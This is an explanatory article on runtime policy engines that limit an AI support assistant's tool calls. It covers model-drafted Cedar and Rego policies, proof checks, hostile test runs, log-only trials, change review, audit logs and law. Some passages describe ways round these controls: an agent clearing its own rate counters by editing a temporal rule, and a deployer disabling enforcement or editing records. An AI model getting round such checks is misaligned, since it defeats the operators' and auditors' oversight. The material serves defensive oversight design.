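Cedar's analysis tools check a policy against both the ceiling and the floor with a solver, which covers every possible request rather than a sample. When a check fails, the solver can return a counterexample. The ceiling check would have caught the refund screen's rule that accidentally let the assistant pay 150 euros, a request outside the ceiling. The floor check would catch `amount < 100` written in place of `amount <= 100`, because the floor includes a refund of exactly 100 euros.

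### Drafting rules from ordinary language

Compliance staff usually write rules as sentences, which a language model can translate into policy code, but the sentences must be exact first. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends stating who may act, what they may do and when. It warns against conditions such as "reasonable" and against "A or B and C", which can be read in two ways. Rules that depend on earlier calls need more detail. For example, "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account, and it may or may not include failed attempts.

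AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a translator that splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest, and checks the results with Dogwood's own tools. Any errors go back to the model for another try. The rules it sets aside include a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, a limit that spans several sessions, and an instruction to redact a number, since the engine can only allow or refuse a call. Setting them aside early keeps the model from producing a rule that compiles but enforces something else.

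AWS gives no accuracy figure for this translator, and one of its examples shows why people should read the output. The source rule forbids starting a transfer unless the caller's identity was verified in the past 15 minutes, but the translator turns it into a `permit` rule. This fails if someone adds a second `permit` rule for transfers without that check, because a request needs to match only one `permit` rule.

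Three studies have measured how often a model drafts a correct policy. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested current models on 375 invented requirements and counted a Cedar policy as correct if it passed every floor and ceiling check. Vatsa and colleagues used 200 requirements and checked whether the policy allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, turned 372 real statements into Rego policies. They compared a single prompt with a pipeline that first extracts who may do what under which conditions and then writes the code.

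| Test | Method | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Cedar | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 33.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Cedar | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 30.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Cedar | Qwen3.5-9B, trained for this task | 46.9% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, Cedar | GPT-6-Luna, direct | 66.0% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, Cedar | GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | 89.0% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Rego | Single prompt | 15.3% |
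| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Rego | Pipeline | 50.3% |

The studies' tests differ too much for their results to be compared. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's figures, for instance, depend on automatically generated tests, so they measure whether the code compiles and behaves sensibly more than whether it does what the author meant.

Most of the wrong policies look fine. Over 97% of the policies from Astra and Opus 5 were valid Cedar. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a company lets its finance managers pay invoices only within working hours. Each invoice also needs approval, except when the manager sends the request from the company's own network. A natural draft puts the network exception in its own rule, which lets managers on the network pay outside working hours.

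Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list four errors that compile without complaint:

- The model writes a default refusal but no active rule for a stated prohibition.
- It drops a condition such as "for their team".
- It turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.
- It leaves out the default, so an unmatched request gets no answer at all, which some software treats as permission.

The single prompt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. Five errors in eight prohibitions would give that percentage, so the sample may be small and the exact rate is uncertain. In an earlier paper, *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), the same two researchers reported that 95.3% of accepted policies compiled. The gap between 95.3% and 50.3% is a good reason to ask any vendor what its accuracy figure measures.

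Specific feedback helps a model correct the policies it writes. Zhou and colleagues' small model got 42.9% of policies right after its first stage of training. When they showed it the failed checks and counterexamples and let it try again, it reached 64.0%. When they told it only that it had failed, it improved by two percentage points. They also trained the model on 1,024 examples from one invented organisation with a fixed set of actions, which raised its score on new rules for that organisation from 7.8% to 94.9%. An organisation with a dozen rules would do better to have a person write them, starting from a model's draft.

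### What analysis and proof can establish

Some policy mistakes can be recognized without knowing what the author intended. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a rule that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, so it can never permit anything. Another rule allows discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is every order. Cedar's analysis finds both mistakes, as well as conflicts such as a `forbid` rule that blocks everything a `permit` rule was meant to allow.

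These checks miss a refund limit of 1,000 euros written in place of 100, because it contradicts nothing. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), researchers deliberately put errors of meaning into correct policies and ran five automatic tests of this kind, for problems such as duplicate rules or a rule that both allows and denies the same access. The tests caught 9.2% of the errors. All five can miss a rule that opens a patient's whole record when the source text allows access only to the patient's identifier.

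Floors and ceilings catch more because they state what the author wants, but they can be wrong too. All 197 policies that AutoCedar completed passed their own checks, yet 19 of them differed from the reference policy. In 16 of the 19, the floor required access that the reference denies, so the proof confirmed a policy that allowed too much. All 19 errors came from the floors and ceilings, so a reviewer's time is better spent on those than on the Cedar code. AutoCedar shows the reviewer one small condition at a time, next to the sentence it came from. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested this with human reviewers.

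A mistake in the vocabulary can pass every later check. Suppose the shop's developers define a field called `has_open_ticket`, and the refund rule, the floor and the ceiling all use it. The proof succeeds even though the assistant can pay any customer who has a ticket open with any clerk. The reviewer has to notice that the field should compare the customer with the ticket on Ada's screen.

Temporal rules get none of Cedar's analysis, so the shop has to test them by running them.

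### Replaying harmless and hostile runs

Forty clerks who each handle fifty tickets a day produce about 40,000 tickets in a month of twenty working days. The shop can run the recorded calls through the new rules and read every refusal. For temporal rules, it has to replay whole sessions in their original order, with parallel calls still overlapping, or it will miss errors like the one that let three parallel transfers past a cap.

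Testing on more tickets gives a tighter limit on the rate of wrong refusals. By the rule of thumb for zero events, if a test finds no wrong refusals in 300 tickets, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or twenty a day at this shop. Finding none in 40,000 tickets lowers that limit to less than 0.01%, provided that next month's tickets resemble last month's.

Real attacks are rare, so staff have to write the hostile runs. They can go through the list of things that must never happen and try to cause each one with every tool. For example, a script might propose a refund to c-402 while c-318's ticket is open, send two refunds at once on one approval, or add a blind copy to an approved email. The script should make the forbidden call itself, because if it only planted text in a ticket, the model might resist the text and leave the rule untested.

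The tests themselves need checking. The refund rule has six conditions, so the shop can make six copies of the rule, each missing a different condition, and run the hostile calls against all of them. If a copy still refuses every hostile call, no test covers the condition it lacks.

Recorded calls can't show how the assistant reacts to a refusal. The shop needs to do some runs with a live model on a copy of its systems to see whether the assistant tells Ada about the refusal, tries a permitted call, or repeats the refused one.

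### Watching the rules without enforcing them

The next step is to test the rule on real traffic, and AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to run a single rule beside the enforced ones. The engine evaluates the rule on every request and logs the result without affecting the caller. The log shows how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed the decision. AWS calls the second count the key signal for promoting the rule to enforcement, because a sustained zero means that enforcing it wouldn't block current traffic.

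A count of zero changed decisions can mislead, though, because the engine compares each log-only rule with the enforced rules but not with other log-only rules. Suppose the shop tries out a `permit` rule for emails to couriers and a `forbid` rule for attachments to outside companies. Default deny already refuses all these emails, so the `forbid` rule changes no decisions and looks harmless. Once the shop promotes both rules, the `forbid` rule blocks every courier email with a photo of the broken kettle attached. The count can also be zero because a mistake in the rule keeps it from ever matching anything, which the hostile runs should reveal.

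AWS has a second setting with the same name that applies to the whole policy engine. In that mode, the gateway enforces no rules, even those marked as active. If someone left it on after a trial, the log would keep recording refusals while the gateway let every call through.

Log-only mode also helps the shop choose thresholds. Some rules use a classifier that returns a confidence score, and the shop has to decide which score is high enough to block. AWS suggests starting at a plausible value such as 0.7 and collecting scores for days or weeks. If people have labelled some examples, the shop can calculate each threshold's precision (the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked) and recall (the share of bad requests that the rule blocks). If there are no labels, AWS advises reading samples from the high, middle and low ranges of the scores.

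### When attacks are rare

Precision can be very low even for a good policy. At Tether's false-positive rate of 4.7%, one attack in 1,000 runs already meant 47 false alarms for each real attack. If only 10 of every 100,000 runs are attacks, the same rate stops about 4,700 harmless runs for at most 10 attacks. In general, if *a* is the share of runs that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that a policy blocks and *f* its false-positive rate, then

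precision = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Even if the policy blocks every attack, the false-positive rate determines almost everything:

| False-positive rate | Harmless runs stopped per 100,000 | Share of stopped runs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 4,700 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

The shop therefore gains little from broadening a rule to stop the last few attacks. Raising *d* from 95% to 100% stops an average of 0.5 more attacks, while halving *f* spares 2,350 honest runs from refusal. The shop can sort the refusals by the rule that caused them and start by narrowing the rules that cause the most.

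Whether 4,700 false alarms are too many depends on how much an attack costs. If a clerk spends two euros' worth of time on each one, the false alarms cost 9,400 euros, or 940 euros per attack prevented. That is far too much if an attacker can get at most a 100-euro refund.

For common refusals like these, it's better to return the reason to the agent so that it can try a permitted route, and to have someone read a sample of the refusals later. Turning them into "ask" verdicts would let harmless runs continue, but answering 4,700 prompts at 33 seconds each would take about 43 hours. People would also see roughly 470 harmless requests for every attack, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 5% of dangerous commands once they had seen 50 or more prompts. At that rate, nine or ten of the ten attacks would get through, whereas an outright block would have stopped them. "Ask" makes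 sense for a rule that rarely fires and where the person knows something that isn't in the policy, such as whether Ada wants to write to the courier.

Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per call or per run. If errors are independent, a check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls will interrupt 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%, of harmless runs that are 50 calls long. That is a higher share than for a check that wrongly blocks 4.7% of runs, although 0.4% looks much lower.

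### Changing the rules

A rule that passes all these tests can still become unsafe if the process for changing it is weak. AWS designed its service so that security, compliance and operations teams can set rules without modifying the agent's code. At the shop, a compliance officer might propose a change, a developer write it, and a second person approve it.

Neither the support assistant nor the coding agent should be able to put a policy change into effect. As AWS argues, a model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits if nobody can trust its plans. The coding agent may draft a change if a person reviews it and the agent has no credential that can publish it.

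Reviewers need help with this because a change can look stricter than it is. In an AWS example, a rule allows bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception so that it applies only to orders above 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but it now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which it used to refuse. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions and reports the new one as more permissive. The shop could require a second approval for any change reported that way and only one approval for changes that are purely stricter.

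The publishing tool's settings are also worth reviewing. One of AWS's sample commands rejects a new rule if validation finds any problem, but its sample for a log-only rule ignores all findings, so a developer who copies the second command into production loses that check.

When someone adds or updates a temporal rule, AWS ends the engine's active temporal sessions. The next request in such a session fails with error code 409, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS says it does this because a session's history only makes sense under the rules that were in force when the session began.

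The empty history makes some rules stricter and others looser. If a supervisor approved a refund at 10:00 and the shop changes a temporal rule at 10:05, the approval is lost and the supervisor has to give it again, which is safe. But if the assistant had used up its five report exports for the hour, it can now make five more. The shop can publish such changes at night, when few sessions are open, and keep its money limits in the refund server. The reset is another reason to keep agents from editing the rules, since an agent could clear its own counters with even a trivial edit to a temporal rule.

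Rules also go out of date when nobody edits them. Every few months the shop can remove the `permit` rules that no call has used and rerun the hostile calls with the current model and tools. If a rule blocks too much, the shop can move it back to log-only mode instead of deleting it.

### What a decision record needs

Suppose Ada complains that the assistant refused a refund of 150 euros, and a reviewer has to find out why three weeks later. The record might look like this:

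```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:40:07.218Z",
  "session": "t-5012",
  "user": "ada",
  "agent": "support-assistant, version 12",
  "call": { "tool": "issue_refund",
            "customer": "c-318", "amount_eur": 150 },
  "facts": { "ticket_customer": "c-318",
             "customer_region": "EU", "clerk_region": "EU",
             "refund_limit_eur": 200 },
  "policy_version": "a41f9c",
  "rules_matched": ["permit: refund-screen",
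                    "forbid: assistant-over-100"],
  "rule_errors": [],
  "verdict": "deny",
  "enforced": true,
  "reason_returned": "Assistant refunds are limited to 100 euros"
}
```

The reviewer can load policy version a41f9c, submit the same call with the same facts, and check that it is refused again. The record has to contain the facts as they were at the time, because Ada's limit or the customer's address may have changed since. `rule_errors` matters because Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, and `enforced` distinguishes a refusal that blocked the call from one that was only logged.

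Some decisions need more:

- For a temporal rule, the record should list the earlier events that the rule counted. AWS's traces give the exact time by which the engine ordered each event and whether it evaluated temporal rules at all, though not whether one of them decided the outcome.
- For a judge model, it should hold the model's version, everything the judge read, and its reply. Running the judge again may produce a different verdict.
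- For an approval, it should show who approved, what the prompt displayed, and the digest of the approved call.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) confirms that the service logs all policy evaluations for auditing. But detailed trace data exist only if the customer has turned on tracing, so the shop should turn it on before the first dispute.

At 8,000 calls a day, the shop logs about 2.9 million records a year. If these include the full arguments of each call, they amount to a second copy of many customers' complaints, addresses and orders, and the database's row and column rules don't apply to that copy. The log also shows how fast each clerk works.

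The shop could keep less in its log by storing the digest of an email and leaving the text in the mail system. A reviewer could then confirm that nobody altered the email, without every reader of the log seeing its contents. If the mail system deletes the email, though, the reviewer can no longer learn what it said. Digests don't hide short values well, since anyone can compute the digest of every amount from 1 to 100 euros and compare. Using a secret key in the calculation prevents that. The shop could also keep refusals and approvals for a year and routine permissions for a month, but it might then discover a wrongly permitted call after deleting the record.

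### What an outside reviewer can rely on

Everything in the record comes from the shop's own software. An auditor or regulator who doubts the shop's honesty needs other evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes twenty mechanisms that governments and auditors could use to oversee AI systems while they run. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is true, and seven enforce limits. The enforcement mechanisms include runtime access policies, which the paper calls "policy-as-code gates".

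Ansari rated each of twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale, mainly from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of AWS. Fifteen were already deployable, two were near-term, two needed more research, and one was speculative. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, giving five the same rating and differing by one point on the other two. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement score was 0.74 when weighted for the size of the disagreements and 0.53 without weighting. Seven items are too few to tell which score is more representative.

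"Deployable" means that a major provider has the underlying technology in production, not that the mechanism works as oversight. For policy-as-code gates, much of the evidence is that providers can make a tool call match a fixed format. A format can require the refund amount to be a number, but it can't check the customer against the open ticket. The rating is therefore generous for the kind of policy the shop needs.

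Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism works against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer of the model, the company that deploys it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Against a user with few resources, thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, three were partly effective and the other seventeen were inadequate. Such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, where it controls the enforcement points, the filters and the log.

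The shop has no such resources, but it faces a similar problem on a small scale. If its managers wanted to hide a leak, they could switch the policy engine to log-only mode for an hour and edit the records afterwards. Two of the three partly effective mechanisms are signatures on tool calls and hardware attestation, in which protected hardware certifies what software it is running. Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' intermediate output, but these signatures let the provider check its own data and don't yet give an outsider proof of the whole exchange. Hardware attestation exists in data centres, but providers don't offer it for ordinary model calls.

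Until they do, an auditor can compare the shop's log with records the shop doesn't control. For example, the card payment company has its own list of refunds. If a refund made through the assistant has no matching decision record, either the call bypassed the check or someone deleted the record. The auditor can also submit test calls without warning and look for them in the log.

A policy engine that runs outside the model keeps working after someone retrains the model, unless that person also controls the software around the model. Ansari rates policy-as-code gates as inadequate against a highly capable person who retrains the model, but that rating covers the whole mechanism, including limits that depend on the model's own behaviour.

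### What the law requires

Few rules written specifically for AI cover what a running model may read or call. Ansari compares the EU, US and UK regimes that use training compute as a threshold and finds that none of the thresholds imposes a duty on how the model is used. The EU threshold applies above 10^25 arithmetic operations, the US has revoked its order, and the UK's code is not legally binding.

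Other parts of the EU AI Act do apply to systems in use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't require a policy engine. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and deploy these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An assistant that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that handles complaints about kettles normally would not.

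Older laws on personal data matter more to the shop. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers its customer records. It requires security that fits the risk and limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. It doesn't prescribe a check on every tool call, but the shop would struggle to justify giving an assistant the whole customer table to settle one complaint. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations to control access to electronic health records and to record activity in the systems that hold them. An agent that reads those records works inside such a system.

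The same data protection rules apply to the decision log. Ansari considers it unresolved whether privacy law permits monitoring individual queries in as much detail as effective enforcement needs. The shop should therefore be able to explain why it keeps each field, who can read it and when it deletes it.
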